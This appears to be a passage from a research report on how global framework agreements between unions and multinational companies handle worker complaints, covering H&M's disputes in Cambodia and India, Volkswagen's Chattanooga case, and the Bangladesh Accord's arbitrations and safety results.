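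Fichter and McCallum (2015), in *Implementing global framework agreements*, contrast ISS, where UNI left the checking to management and nobody reported a breach, with G4S, a British security company that signed with UNI after a long union campaign. They blame the agreements' poor record on "social partnership", in which headquarters and unions that are used to cooperating negotiate a text without the workers who most need it. They want unions to adopt a "conflict partnership", in which the two sides keep talking but accept that they will also fight.

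UNI and its member unions had already been fighting G4S, so they had organisers and contacts who could use the agreement. G4S would therefore probably draw more complaints than ISS, even if it treated its workers no worse. The language of partnership doesn't show whether the relationship behind an agreement was cooperative or hostile. G4S also spoke of a "new partnership with UNI" in its statement at the signing, quoted in Eurofound's *UK-based multinational signs first international framework agreement*.

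The comparison covers only two companies, and they differ in more than their relations with UNI. But conditions in both cleaning and security probably discourage complaints. Helfen and colleagues describe high staff turnover, low pay and few union members in such services. A cleaner who expects to leave within a few months has little reason to risk a complaint.

A lack of complaints is stronger evidence of compliance when workers are more likely to report breaches. If a company has 20 serious breaches a year and each has a 1 per cent chance of reaching headquarters, there is an 82 per cent chance that headquarters hears of none. If each has a 30 per cent chance, the probability of hearing of none falls below 0.1 per cent. For someone who initially thinks the company is equally likely to have 20 breaches or none, a year without reports raises the probability of a clean record from 50 to only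 55 per cent if the reporting rate is 1 per cent, but to more than 99.9 per cent if it is 30 per cent.

The real reporting rate has probably been closer to the lower figure in many places. Fichter and Sydow (2012), in *Organization and Regulation of Employment Relations in Transnational Supply and Production Networks*, found that the agreements were largely unknown to subsidiaries and local unions in all four countries they studied (Brazil, India, Turkey and the United States). Those who did know of an agreement often didn't understand how to use it locally. The study also found a number of successful cases, so the agreements could be used.

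An increase in reported breaches is not always bad news, because a well-run agreement brings more of them to light. Haipeter and colleagues had other reasons for not judging the agreements by the number of complaints. Only companies with electronic reporting systems had figures, it was unclear what qualified as a result, and a count would give trivial and serious problems the same weight. Other company programmes might also have solved some of the problems, which would make it hard to credit the agreements.

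A company that receives no complaints can check fairly cheaply whether this reflects good compliance. It can ask a sample of workers whether they know about the agreement and would dare to use it, and it can audit some randomly chosen plants together with the unions. If one plant in ten has a serious breach and the auditors always recognise it, visiting 20 randomly chosen plants gives an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. Machines, where employee representatives said they received few complaints and hardly any serious ones, would be a good place to try this.

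## Complaints and disputes settled inside the agreement

Most agreements with a dispute procedure set out steps for resolving a reported breach, starting with talks at the workplace. If those fail, the national union takes the case to national management, and if that fails too, the global union federation takes it to headquarters. Some agreements add a joint committee, and in a few the last step is an outside mediator or arbitrator.

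Avelar Pereira found references to mediation or arbitration mostly in the agreements of European companies, particularly Swedish ones. Only one of the 42 agreements in Bourque's 2006 sample had an arbitration board. Other companies promise much less. The Japanese retailer Aeon promises joint efforts to resolve problems early. At GEA, a German engineering company, the parties discuss problems at an annual meeting, so a complaint could wait almost a year.

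### A factory closure in India

One complaint, made under H&M's agreement with IndustriALL and the Swedish union IF Metall, is documented almost from start to finish. On 8 June 2020 Gokaldas Exports, an Indian supplier of H&M, shut a factory in Karnataka and dismissed all 1,257 workers. The factory was the only one of Gokaldas's more than 20 production units with a union, and about 900 of the workers had joined. Gokaldas blamed cancelled orders from H&M, which replied that it had paid for all the clothes produced. Both statements could be true, since H&M might have paid for finished clothes and ordered fewer new ones.

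The factory's management decides complaints at the first step, and here management had caused the dispute. That evening the workers began a sit-in that lasted 50 days, after which they received the pay they were owed, according to IndustriALL's *Union wins reinstatement of 1,257 workers in India* (2021). Their union federation also sought conciliation through the government's labour department, because Indian law requires a factory of that size to get permission before laying people off.

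IndustriALL sent its first letter on 9 June. The next step was the national monitoring committee, a joint body of H&M and union representatives set up under the framework agreement. Gokaldas refused to attend its meetings until 8 July and then made no commitment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Gokaldas Exports continues union busting in India*. Meanwhile, Gokaldas officials went to the workers' home villages and pressed them to resign. The committee had no power to stop this because Gokaldas had never signed the agreement.

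The unions then sought help from Gokaldas's customers. IndustriALL held a global day of action on 4 September, and the Worker Rights Consortium, an American labour monitoring group, pressed Gap and Columbia. H&M announced that it would stop ordering if Gokaldas did not respect freedom of association. On 1 February 2021, nearly eight months after the closure, Gokaldas agreed to offer all 1,257 people work at two other factories, with transport. It also agreed to recognise the union as sole bargaining agent for three years in any factory where more than 20 per cent of workers were members.

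Nagaraj (2021), reporting for the Thomson Reuters Foundation, called the settlement a rare win for labour unions, but relied on the unions for its terms because it was not yet public. An offer of work after eight months is less useful to someone who has already had to find another job. The only unionised factory also stayed shut, but the union had won a right to bargain that it could use at the company's other sites.

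The agreement's main contribution was probably H&M's threat to leave, which the company might have hesitated to make otherwise. But the threat came only after workers had held out for 50 days, which few garment workers could have done. IndustriALL's account does not mention the last two steps of the dispute procedure, H&M's global joint committee and the outside mediator.

### Where complaints stall

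Avelar Pereira interviewed union officials, company representatives, researchers and campaigners in Cambodia and Sweden in 2019 and 2020 about how H&M's and Inditex's agreements worked. The leader of the Cambodian union that had used H&M's agreement most often said that settling disputes at the factory "does not work satisfactorily", but that the national committee "functions much better". This is to be expected, because complaints made at the factory usually go to the people they are about.

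The Cambodian committee has three members from H&M and three from Cambodian union federations, and normally meets once a month. It compares the supplier's decision with labour law, the awards of Cambodia's Arbitration Council and the framework agreement. If it finds a violation, it plans how to deal with the supplier. H&M listed five cases involving the committee, and the interviewees described four of them in some detail.

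| Complaint | Highest step | Position in early 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| An unfair dismissal | National committee | Resolved, with the help of two committee meetings |
| Dismissal of three workers who tried to found a union | Global joint committee | Workers reinstated and compensated in 2018, after 11 to 12 months |
| Repeated illegal renewal of short-term contracts | National committee | Outside the agreement according to H&M; pending according to the union |
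| Closure of a factory that supplied several brands | Probably H&M headquarters | Pending since 2016 |

In the third case, H&M said the factory did not produce for it. A brand can easily be mistaken about this when suppliers subcontract without permission, and H&M conceded in one such dispute that the factory might have been an unauthorised subcontractor. The unions and H&M kept no shared register of cases, so they disagreed about which were closed. H&M counted three closed and two pending, while a union still regarded one of the three as open.

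The fourth case stalled over severance pay. H&M said it had bought only a small part of the factory's output, which the workers disputed, and that it would contribute only if the other buyers did too. Any brand can take this position and wait for the others. No one at any level of the dispute process had the authority to set H&M's share.

Other complaints never entered the procedure. All five cases came from two federations with seats on the committee, four of them from the same one. Other unions suspected the committee's members of serving their own interests. Cambodian unions compete fiercely for members, and one of the factories in dispute had 21 unions. A seat on the committee gives a union an advantage in recruiting, so unions without one have a reason not to bring complaints to it. According to Kaltenborn, Neset and Norpoth's *Implementation of the H&M Global Framework Agreement in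 Cambodia* (2020), which Avelar Pereira draws on, the committee also failed to settle a dispute involving two of its own member federations.

Inditex had no such committee in Cambodia. The same union leader had seven complaints pending under its agreement and expected an answer by the end of February 2020, but all seven were still unresolved in March. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by the agreement's coordinators, Boix and Garrido, that they had settled practically every conflict they detected. But their claim covers many countries up to 2017, and the Cambodian complaints may have come later. Interviewees attributed the difference from H&M partly to Inditex's smaller local staff.

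Staff numbers can't be the whole explanation. The sportswear brand Puma had one staff member in Cambodia and no framework agreement, yet one interviewee said that a Puma supplier dismissed a union leader on a Friday and took the person back the following Monday. This is a single anecdote, but a former H&M employee and the union leader with the seven complaints both thought that an honest commitment mattered more than the number of staff.

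Speed matters because if a union's founders are dismissed and reinstated only a year later, their colleagues have had a year to conclude that joining is dangerous. FIDH's *International Framework Agreements (IFAs)* warns that delays and the return of supposedly solved problems would undermine confidence in the dispute process, the most prominent feature of the German car maker Daimler's agreement.

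Even a slow procedure may be better than what national law offers. Under a 2016 Cambodian law, only unions with "most representative status", which requires at least 30 per cent of the workforce as members, can file a collective dispute. Far fewer cases have reached the Arbitration Council since then. H&M's agreement has no such threshold, and unions outside IndustriALL can use it with IndustriALL's consent.

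British unions have similarly used framework agreements to make up for weak rights at home. Mustchin and Martínez Lucio (2017), in *Transnational collective agreements and the development of new spaces for union action*, compared four multinationals operating in Britain. They found that the agreements had little formal influence, but that unions invoked them in particular disputes and could gain influence by doing so if they coordinated their work in the workplace and across the firm. Many of the Cambodian successes also came without a formal complaint. In three cases, managers at H&M suppliers opposed new unions, and the federation contacted H&M, which told the suppliers to respect the workers' rights. All three unions were formed. Counts of formal cases therefore understate how much unions use an agreement, though a union could also write to H&M without one.

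### H&M's agreement and its mediator

H&M, IndustriALL and IF Metall signed their agreement in 2015 and made it permanent in 2016. It covers the factories of H&M's direct suppliers and their subcontractors, and refers to 20 ILO conventions. H&M promised to "actively use all its possible leverage" to make suppliers respect human and trade union rights. Under the agreement, a supplier does not automatically lose H&M's business for a violation.

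The 2015 text also set out each step for resolving disputes. Workplace negotiation came first, with help from national unions or the country's own dispute procedures where needed. If that failed, the parties could ask the national monitoring committee for help. If that committee could not agree, it could refer the issue to the global joint industrial relations development committee, which has equal numbers from each side and meets at least once a year. If the global committee also failed, the parties could agree to appoint a mediator, so H&M could prevent mediation by refusing. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour rights groups, criticised the text at the time because the mediation was non-binding and workers had no safe channel for complaints.

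By December 2018, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Indonesia, Myanmar and Turkey had national committees. That month the committees' members met in Phnom Penh and agreed on a common procedure for handling cases. IndustriALL (2018) reported that suppliers and factory unions had resolved many disputes that year, but gave no number. According to Avelar Pereira, under new guidelines a union should bring a case within three weeks, and no case should be more than a year old.

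The deadlines should help settle disputes faster, since evidence is easier to collect when a dispute is fresh. But three weeks is very little time for workers who have never heard of the agreement. Such workers were common in Cambodia, where H&M trained suppliers and union leaders and relied on the unions to tell everyone else.

An IndustriALL representative said that by February 2020 the global committee had received only one complaint, from Cambodia, about the three union founders. Unions and H&M said that nobody had used the mediator in Cambodia. Inditex's agreement also lets the parties turn to the ILO or another third party when they disagree about what the text means, but by 2017 they had not needed to.

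The renewed H&M agreement changed the last step in settling disputes. According to IndustriALL's general secretary, Atle Høie, it contains a dispute mechanism "bound by the decision of the independent mediator". Mediators normally help the parties agree but don't decide the outcome, so this one will act more like an arbitrator. Mizuno, a Japanese sportswear company, had already gone further in its renewed agreement of October 2020, which provides for final and binding arbitration. This takes place in Tokyo if the complaint is against the company or the Japanese unions, and in Switzerland if it is against IndustriALL.

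H&M renewed its agreement in August 2024. IndustriALL (2024) announced the renewal on 26 August, and H&M Group published nearly the same text. Singsit (2026), in *H&M, IndustriALL, IF Metall renew GFA to protect garment workers*, presents it as news in August 2026, but with the same quotations and the same reference to eight years of partnership. IndustriALL's account of the agreement's tenth anniversary also gives 2024 as the year of renewal, so there is no reason to think the parties signed again in 2026.

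The agreement's coverage seems to have shrunk. IndustriALL put it at 1.6 million workers in about 1,900 factories in 2015, and the figures in the 2024 announcement are more than one million workers and around 1,000 factories. H&M may now buy from fewer factories, or the parties may have counted differently.

The mediator's decision binds the parties, which do not include suppliers. This limit matters little when the dispute is about H&M's own conduct. In the Cambodian closure case, a mediator could have decided whether H&M owed the workers severance pay and how much, and H&M would have had to accept the decision even if no other brand paid.

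A mediator could have done much less in another Cambodian case, described by Kaltenborn and colleagues. A factory dismissed 105 workers after a strike over piece rates. The Arbitration Council ordered their reinstatement, but the Labour Court sided with management, and it later emerged that management had bribed the judge. H&M pressed the factory to follow the Council's award, but bought too little of the factory's output to make it comply. Even if a mediator had ordered H&M to do everything in its power, the factory could still have refused to reinstate the workers.

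No dispute appears to have reached the binding mediator. When the parties marked the agreement's tenth anniversary in 2025, they listed achievements including training, guidelines on harassment and safety, and three new collective agreements in Cambodia, but no mediated case. The collective agreements came through ACT, an initiative for industry-wide bargaining that several brands support, so they can't be credited to the framework agreement alone. In IndustriALL's *Ten years of advancing workers’ rights under global framework agreement with H&M* (2025), union leaders from Bangladesh, Turkey and Indonesia said the agreement had helped their unions, for example in bargaining or resisting union-busting, but gave no numbers.

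The mediator may be useful even if nobody uses it, because H&M has a reason to settle before mediation if it expects to lose. But the clause would also go unused if unions did not know about it or needed H&M's consent to start the procedure, and the parties did not explain in their announcement who can start it. They could help outsiders tell these possibilities apart by publishing a list of complaints with the date of each step, because cases should have moved faster since 2024 if the prospect of mediation leads H&M to settle earlier.

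### When a company refuses to act

Unions that get nowhere with the internal complaint procedure usually turn to publicity. Several agreements require the parties to try the procedure first, which gives the company some protection and the union a reason to set a deadline. In the case of the 105 strikers, the union did not want H&M to drop the factory, because H&M would then have lost what influence it had. The Clean Clothes Campaign instead targeted the factory's main customer, a Japanese clothing brand. With IndustriALL's help, this got 54 of the 105 reinstated. A campaigner in Cambodia told Avelar Pereira that public shaming had worked best with H&M too, despite its agreement.

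A strike in the company's home country can hurt it much more, but unions there seldom have a strong reason to call one. Their members would lose pay over someone else's dispute, and many legal systems restrict strikes in support of other workers. Such strikes are unusual, which is partly why the New Zealand dairy workers who helped Nestlé's Peruvian strikers in 1973 are remembered. H&M doesn't make its clothes in Sweden, so IF Metall has no H&M garment factory there to shut.

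Unions can also complain to a government under the OECD's guidelines for responsible conduct by multinational companies. Every government that adheres to the guidelines must run a national contact point, where a union can file a complaint whether or not the company has signed a framework agreement. If the contact point accepts the case, it offers to mediate and publishes a statement at the end. It can't award compensation or make the company take part, and it depends on its government's willingness to act. A complaint is therefore most useful against a company that won't talk to the union but cares what its home government thinks. H&M's renewed agreement commits the parties to work together on due diligence in line with the same guidelines, so a union could cite one in support of the other. Some agreements also let the parties go to court.

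Finally, the federation can suspend or end the agreement. In December 2018, IndustriALL threatened to suspend its agreement with Volkswagen, calling suspension "the strongest sign of disagreement available."

### Volkswagen and Chattanooga

Volkswagen signed its agreement, the Declaration on Social Rights and Industrial Relations, in 2002. The United Auto Workers (UAW) lost a vote at the company's plant in Chattanooga, Tennessee, in 2014, but in December 2015 a group of 152 skilled workers there voted to join. DW reported that Volkswagen refused to bargain with them unless all hourly workers voted. In August 2016 the National Labor Relations Board ruled for the union, and Volkswagen appealed. The company had a legal argument about which workers should form a bargaining unit, but IndustriALL said its refusal to bargain breached both the framework agreement and American law.

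The dispute went through every step in the agreement. IndustriALL's congress passed a resolution in 2016, Volkswagen unions from around the world met in Chattanooga in April 2017, and the company's world works council tried to persuade management. On 30 November 2018, IndustriALL's executive committee gave Volkswagen until 21 January to withdraw its appeal, or IndustriALL would suspend the agreement and plan a media campaign, demonstrations and industrial action.

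Volkswagen answered on 15 January that it would accept the board's final ruling, but it did not withdraw the appeal. IndustriALL suspended the agreement on 21 January (IndustriALL 2019). Valter Sanches, then its general secretary, told the company in a strikingly polite letter that this was not a cancellation and that he regretted the step. He called Volkswagen a very important partner that generally treated its employees very well (Sanches 2019, *Suspension of the "Declaration on Social Rights and Industrial Relations at Volkswagen"*).

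In June 2019, the United Auto Workers (UAW) lost a plant-wide vote at Volkswagen's Chattanooga factory by 833 to 776. IndustriALL's *UAW loses election at VW Chattanooga by narrow margin* accused Volkswagen of being "anything but neutral" and of paying law firms that specialise in defeating unions. In 2024 the workers voted three to one to join the union (UAW, 2026). In February 2026, 96 per cent of those voting approved a four-year contract with a 20 per cent wage increase (Bloomberg Government, *Tennessee Volkswagen Workers Ratify Landmark Union Contract*, 2026).

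The threat of suspension seems to have achieved very little. In response, Volkswagen promised to obey a final ruling, which it would have had to obey anyway, and five months after the suspension it was still fighting the union, if IndustriALL's description is right. By the 2024 campaign its behaviour had apparently changed. Redmond, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complained that Volkswagen had stayed neutral, so that workers heard only the union's side. IndustriALL still says that management failed for a very long time to show the required neutrality. The suspension and the works council's support for the Chattanooga workers may both have contributed to the change. But the union had also won record contracts at the three big Detroit car makers in 2023, which gave workers in Tennessee a much better reason to vote for it.

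Suspension could hardly have hurt Volkswagen, because unions represented workers at 121 of its 122 factories in 2019 and its working relationships with them did not depend on the declaration. For the same reason, IndustriALL risked little by suspending it. If a federation suspended an agreement at a company with few unions, workers would lose their only route to headquarters and the federation would lose its standing to complain. The threat of suspension would probably matter more to a company like Ballast Nedam, which wanted its federation to vouch for it to governments and private clients.

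## Binding arbitration in the garment industry's safety agreements

Unions in dispute with a company over a global framework agreement can complain, campaign or suspend the agreement, but very few can take the company to a tribunal. Clothing brands gave unions that power after the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which housed several garment factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Three weeks later, IndustriALL and UNI signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a five-year agreement with brands that bought clothes from Bangladesh. More than 40 companies had signed by late May and 67 by early July, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013).

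### What the brands agreed to

Each brand had to sort its Bangladeshi suppliers into three groups. The first group, which had to make at least 30 per cent of the brand's clothes in Bangladesh, got inspections, repairs and fire safety training. The second group, the brand's other major or long-term suppliers, got inspections and repairs. Together, these two groups had to make at least 65 per cent of the brand's clothes there. The third group, factories with occasional or small orders, got only a limited inspection, but if this revealed a high risk at a factory, the brand had to treat it like those in the second group.

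A steering committee ran the programme. The unions and the companies each had up to three seats, and the ILO provided a neutral chair. The committee appointed a safety inspector who could not work for any company, union or factory at the same time, and it could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. The inspector had two weeks after each visit to send a report to the factory, its workers' representatives and the brands, and at most six weeks to publish it with any repair plan. Outsiders could therefore learn that a building had cracked columns, but the parties kept confidential which brands bought from it.

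Once the inspector had ordered repairs, the brand had to require the factory to finish them by fixed dates. It also had to agree to prices that made the work financially feasible, or help in another way, such as with a loan. If the factory closed for repairs, the brand had to make it keep paying its workers for up to six months. If the factory refused to take part, the brand had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it, then make reasonable efforts to find the workers jobs at safe suppliers. Each brand paid for the inspections in proportion to its production in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year.

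These terms address two problems that limit the effect of framework agreements on suppliers. A factory owner can afford to lose one small customer, but under the Accord every signatory that bought from the factory had the same duty to leave. The brands also promised to keep their orders from the main suppliers at about the previous level for two years, if commercially viable, which gave owners some assurance that they could recover the cost of repairs.

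Unions could also enforce the brands' own duties. Any party could take a dispute to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide it by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the award under the New York Convention.

A tribunal would judge only the brand's conduct, much of which is easy to check, such as whether the brand warned a factory that had missed a deadline. The duty to make repairs financially feasible is much vaguer. A buyer and a factory owner can easily disagree about whether the price of a shirt leaves enough money for a sprinkler system.

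### The two cases in The Hague

IndustriALL and UNI began arbitration against one fashion brand in July 2016 and another in October. They accused both brands of failing to make suppliers finish repairs on time and failing to make the repairs affordable. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017), they asked the tribunal to declare that the brands had violated the Accord and to make them set aside money for repairs and pay workers extra for working in dangerous buildings. The court, an intergovernmental body in The Hague, administered both cases, and three arbitrators heard them.

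The steering committee had already failed to settle either dispute. Its investigators agreed that the second brand had no systematic way of managing repairs until early 2016. But the three company members found no merit in the complaint, the three union members found merit in it, and the committee's chair, from the ILO, did not break the tie.

Both brands argued that the unions therefore could not go to arbitration, because the Accord allowed appeals against the committee's decisions and the committee had not made a decision. The tribunal rejected this objection on 4 September 2017. If it had agreed, the companies' three committee members could have blocked any future case by voting against the unions. The arbitrators noted that the Accord did not prescribe the form of a decision, and that a 21-day limit hardly suggested a long written procedure. The committee had examined the complaints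 thoroughly and put its conclusion in writing, so the unions could proceed.

The brands could have delayed the case much longer. The arbitration clause named no place, no governing law and nobody to appoint the presiding arbitrator if the parties disagreed. It also relied on a United Nations model law that is meant to help countries draft legislation and does not work as a set of procedural rules. Both brands criticised the clause but agreed to use the UN's standard arbitration rules for these two disputes. Levine, who was the tribunal's secretary, and Ambast warn in *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2020) that settling such points after a dispute has begun can cause significant delays. The next version of the Accord, in force from 2018, specified the rules, the court, The Hague as the place of arbitration and Dutch law.

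The unions also wanted to publish the brands' names and most of the documents. The brands wanted to keep even the existence of the cases secret and said that disclosure would irreparably damage their reputations. The tribunal allowed the Permanent Court of Arbitration to publish redacted orders and basic facts about the cases, but kept the brands' names confidential (*Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, 2017).

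| Event | First brand | Second brand |
|---|---|---|
| Unions file the case | 8 July 2016 | 11 October 2016 |
| Tribunal accepts the claims | 4 September 2017 | 4 September 2017 |
| Parties report a settlement | 15 December 2017 | 18 January 2018 |
| Sum | Undisclosed | $2.3 million |
| Tribunal closes the case | 17 July 2018 | 17 July 2018 |

IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* (2017) reports that the first settlement provided "substantial funds" for repairs. In the second, the brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund that supports the two federations' work for supply chain workers, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018). The $2 million is about $13,000 per factory. That might pay for some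 fire doors but would not pay for strengthening a building, so the factory owners presumably still had to pay for most of the major work.

### Why the brands settled

The possibility of arbitration had not been enough to make the second brand comply. When the unions filed their case, the arbitration clause was more than three years old, but none of the brand's known supplier factories had finished its repairs, and all of them still had at least one high-risk hazard.

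Filing the case seems to have helped somewhat. IndustriALL says the filing spurred several of the brand's factories to make repairs, including one that went from having completed about 50 per cent of them to more than 90 per cent in a year. But 15 months after the filing, many of the brand's other factories had still completed only about 50 per cent. By then, factories across the programme had fixed 83 per cent of the hazards found in the first round of inspections.

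Both brands settled only after they had lost the argument over admissibility. The tribunal ordered the parties to produce documents by 21 November 2017. Two days after the deadline, the unions and the first brand suspended their case, including all document deadlines, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018). They settled three weeks later. The second brand signed its settlement eight days after the unions filed their reply to its defence, according to Covington (2018), the law firm that represented the unions. A hearing was due in March.

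The tribunal never ruled on whether either brand had violated the Accord, so the brands paid because of the threat of an award. The ruling on admissibility made that threat much more credible. As an invented example, suppose a brand thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the tribunal will refuse to hear the case, and a 60 per cent chance that it will have to pay $6 million if the case is heard. Its expected loss is $1.8 million, so it rejects an offer to settle for $2.3 million. Once the tribunal accepts the case, the expected loss doubles to $3.6 million, and settling for $2.3 million becomes the better choice.

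The unions and brands may also have settled partly because the Accord was due to expire in May 2018. Factories had to finish their repairs by then, and both settlements set conditions for the parties to meet by 30 April.

Public pressure is a less likely explanation for why the brands paid in these two cases. Their names were secret, so no campaign targeted them by name, although they may have worried that their names would leak. In most disputes under framework agreements, by contrast, unions complained and campaigned at the same time, so it's hard to tell which of the two worked.

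Arbitration was also expensive. The unions had to deposit €150,000 for the two cases before the tribunal had decided anything, and they relied on lawyers who worked for free. More than 200 companies had signed the Accord, so a brand that was slightly behind on repairs could reasonably expect the unions to pursue a company with a worse record.

### What changed in the factories

By January 2018 the Accord's engineers had inspected more than 1,800 factories and found over 118,500 fire, electrical and structural hazards. Factories had fixed 83 per cent of the hazards from the first round of inspections, but only 500 factories had finished at least 90 per cent of their repairs. Progress was much slower than the brands had promised, but far more than researchers have documented under any framework agreement.

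Repair counts don't show what would have happened without the Accord, or whether workers paid for the repairs through lower wages. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, studied both questions with six rounds of Bangladesh's labour force survey. They compared garment workers with other workers before and after Rana Plaza, both in the districts with most of the export factories and in the rest of the country. If garment workers' position improved relative to other workers' in the export districts but not elsewhere, the likely cause is something that affected the export factories.

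One study found that working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations. If conditions follow a bell curve, that would move a worker from the middle of the range to about the 79th percentile. Wages rose by about 10 per cent, so workers do not seem to have given up pay for safety.

The wage result is fragile, however, because it depends on the comparison group. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (2020), an earlier working-paper version of the study, uses the same survey but compares garment workers with a weighted mix of other industries that had followed similar trends before the collapse. It also finds that conditions improved, by 0.45 standard deviations. But women's wages rose by about 20 per cent in 2013 and had fallen 20 to 25 per cent below the comparison group by 2016, so the two versions reach opposite conclusions about women's pay. We can be more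 confident that conditions improved, because both versions support that finding.

The working paper also suggests that brands only partly kept their promise to make repairs affordable. Factories financed most of the work themselves while buyers pressed them to cut prices. Some raised workers' production targets to cover the cost, and some closed.

Neither version can separate the Accord's effects from those of other changes. In December 2013 the government raised the industry's minimum wage, which could easily explain a 10 per cent rise in pay. Some buyers also became less willing to use factories that subcontracted to smaller ones, where conditions were generally worse. And a group of mostly American buyers had started a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety.

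### A randomised trial under the Alliance

The Alliance's 29 members, including Walmart, Costco and Target, inspected factories and demanded repairs. But no unions were party to the agreement, and its members accepted fewer binding obligations than the Accord's members did, particularly on paying for repairs.

The strongest evidence about any of these programmes comes from the Alliance. After Rana Plaza, Bangladesh required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many did not comply. Boudreau, in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, persuaded the Alliance to enforce this law first at a randomly chosen half of 84 supplier factories. For six months it gave committee members a little training, required reports, and checked on the factories by email, phone and visits. Because the order was random, any later difference between the two halves probably came from the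 enforcement.

Compliance with the law rose by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move a typical factory to about the 59th percentile. An index of physical safety and awareness rose by 0.16, and at the factories that kept records, the share of workers who visited the medical clinic fell by 15 to 16 per cent. Reports of minor injuries rose slightly, probably because workers became more willing to report them. Boudreau found no harm to wages, jobs or productivity. The gain in compliance was still there four or five months later, but the remaining difference in safety was no longer statistically significant.

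Safety improved only at the better-managed factories, and workers at the others reported lower job satisfaction. A buyer can force a badly run factory to hold committee meetings, but the meetings may not achieve much if managers can't act on what they hear.

The trial shows that buyers can improve compliance without a union or a tribunal to hold them to their promises. But all 84 factories already supplied Alliance members, so the trial tested the effect of one extra measure, not the whole programme. The gains look small next to the 0.80 that Bossavie and colleagues found, but the two figures come from different indices, so we can't compare them directly.

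### How much arbitration added

Donaghey and Reinecke (2017), in *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility*, compare the Accord and the Alliance as two models of regulating work across borders. They describe the Accord as industrial democracy because organised labour helps govern the programme. The Alliance followed the corporate social responsibility model, in which companies design a programme and workers receive its benefits. The term "industrial democracy" fits the Accord's steering committee better than its factories, since few Bangladeshi garment workers had a union.

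The Alliance is the best guide to what the Accord might have achieved without arbitration, because the two programmes began in the same year, in the same country and in response to the same disaster. When it closed at the end of 2018, the Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93 per cent of their repairs. The Accord's figure of 83 per cent dates from almost a year earlier, and the two programmes did not count repairs in quite the same way. Still, the Alliance was not far behind the Accord, as it should have been if arbitration had been essential for most repairs.

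Both had technical inspections and a large group of buyers who could all stop ordering from a factory that refused to cooperate. Together these probably account for most of the repairs. World attention after Rana Plaza was also important because it made brands join.

However, this comparison probably understates what arbitration added. Some factories supplied members of both programmes, so the Accord's engineers may have improved the Alliance's figures. The Alliance also had a competitor with stricter rules, so critics would have noticed if it had fallen behind. Both programmes cut off factories that refused repairs, which raised the average among the remaining factories.

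The Accord and the Alliance also attracted different brands. A company that expected to fall short of its commitments had good reason to choose the Alliance, because unions could take it to a tribunal under the Accord. We therefore can't assume that the Alliance's members would have behaved like the Accord's members if they had signed it instead.

Arbitration probably made the most difference with brands that had signed and then neglected their duties. The unions filed their cases more than three years after the collapse, when newspapers had largely stopped covering it and the steering committee could not agree. Publicity and goodwill were not getting money from the second brand, but 15 months later it agreed to pay $2.3 million.

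### The programme since 2018

The 2018 Accord extended the programme to May 2021, but allowed it to end earlier if a committee of brands, unions, factory owners, the ILO and the government agreed unanimously that a Bangladeshi regulator was ready to take over. Instead, a private body, the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, took over the Accord's inspections in Bangladesh in June 2020, after the government and factory owners had pressed the Accord to leave.

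Factory owners, brands and unions share control of the council equally. That may make factory owners more willing to cooperate, but it also gives them a say in the body that inspects them, which they did not have under the 2013 steering committee. Unions can still hold brands to their commitments, but much of their evidence would have to come from the council's inspectors. If those inspectors became more lenient, a brand could formally meet its obligations while its suppliers' buildings got worse.

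The brands and unions replaced the Accord with an International Accord in 2021 and renewed it from 1 November 2023. The new version lets them start programmes in other countries and commits them to expand gradually on the basis of feasibility studies (International Accord, 2023). They also agreed to consider letting workers use the complaints system for problems other than safety.

Pakistan, the first country added, got its own Accord in January 2023, more than a decade after the fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi. The parties renewed it from 1 January 2026, and at the end of the year it will roll over until 31 December 2029. More than 100 brands had signed again by early February, but four, including Hugo Boss and LPP, said they did not intend to, according to IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* (2026). A brand that stays out may still benefit if its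 suppliers also work for signatories, because other companies then pay for the inspections.

In September 2026 the number of signatories reached 300, the highest for any version of the agreement (Lawler, 2026, *300 apparel brands and retails sign the International Accord*). The signatories have headquarters in 26 countries and buy about $26 billion worth of goods a year from Bangladesh and Pakistan, according to the International Accord. More than 3.4 million people work in the at least 2,000 factories that supply them.

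The settlements of 2017 and 2018 did not scare brands away. Potential signatories knew that arbitration could cost them money, but also that the tribunal had kept the brands' names out of the news, which may have reassured them. That secrecy makes signing safer for companies, but it also prevents shoppers and investors from knowing which signatories broke their promises.

The secretariat describes the next three-year term as automatic, which would extend the agreement to the end of October 2029. IndustriALL has spoken of renegotiation. Both could happen, since the parties can change the terms of an agreement that would otherwise renew unchanged. Automatic renewal protects the unions if the talks fail, but it also lets a brand that dislikes a proposed improvement wait for the existing terms to renew.

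### Wages and harassment

Safety is an easier subject for a binding agreement than wages. Engineers can agree on whether a staircase is wide enough, but no technical standard determines how large a wage increase should be. A factory also pays for a staircase once, while a wage increase costs money every month.

ACT (Action, Collaboration, Transformation), an agreement between brands and IndustriALL, tries to raise wages through national, industry-wide collective bargaining. Its members also promise to change how they buy, according to Due Diligence Design's *Global company-trade union agreements* (2023), a brief that IndustriALL commissioned. If every factory in a country has to pay the same increase, none loses orders to a local competitor that pays less, although orders could still move to another country.

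In Cambodia, ACT has moved from general promises to legally binding commitments by brands, but only about a dozen brands had made them by 2025. When IndustriALL published *ACT Cambodia agreement and wage increases explained* in October 2026, it was still urging investors to push more brands to sign. A few brands can support a wage agreement, but they can't make it affordable for factories that sell most of their output to other buyers.

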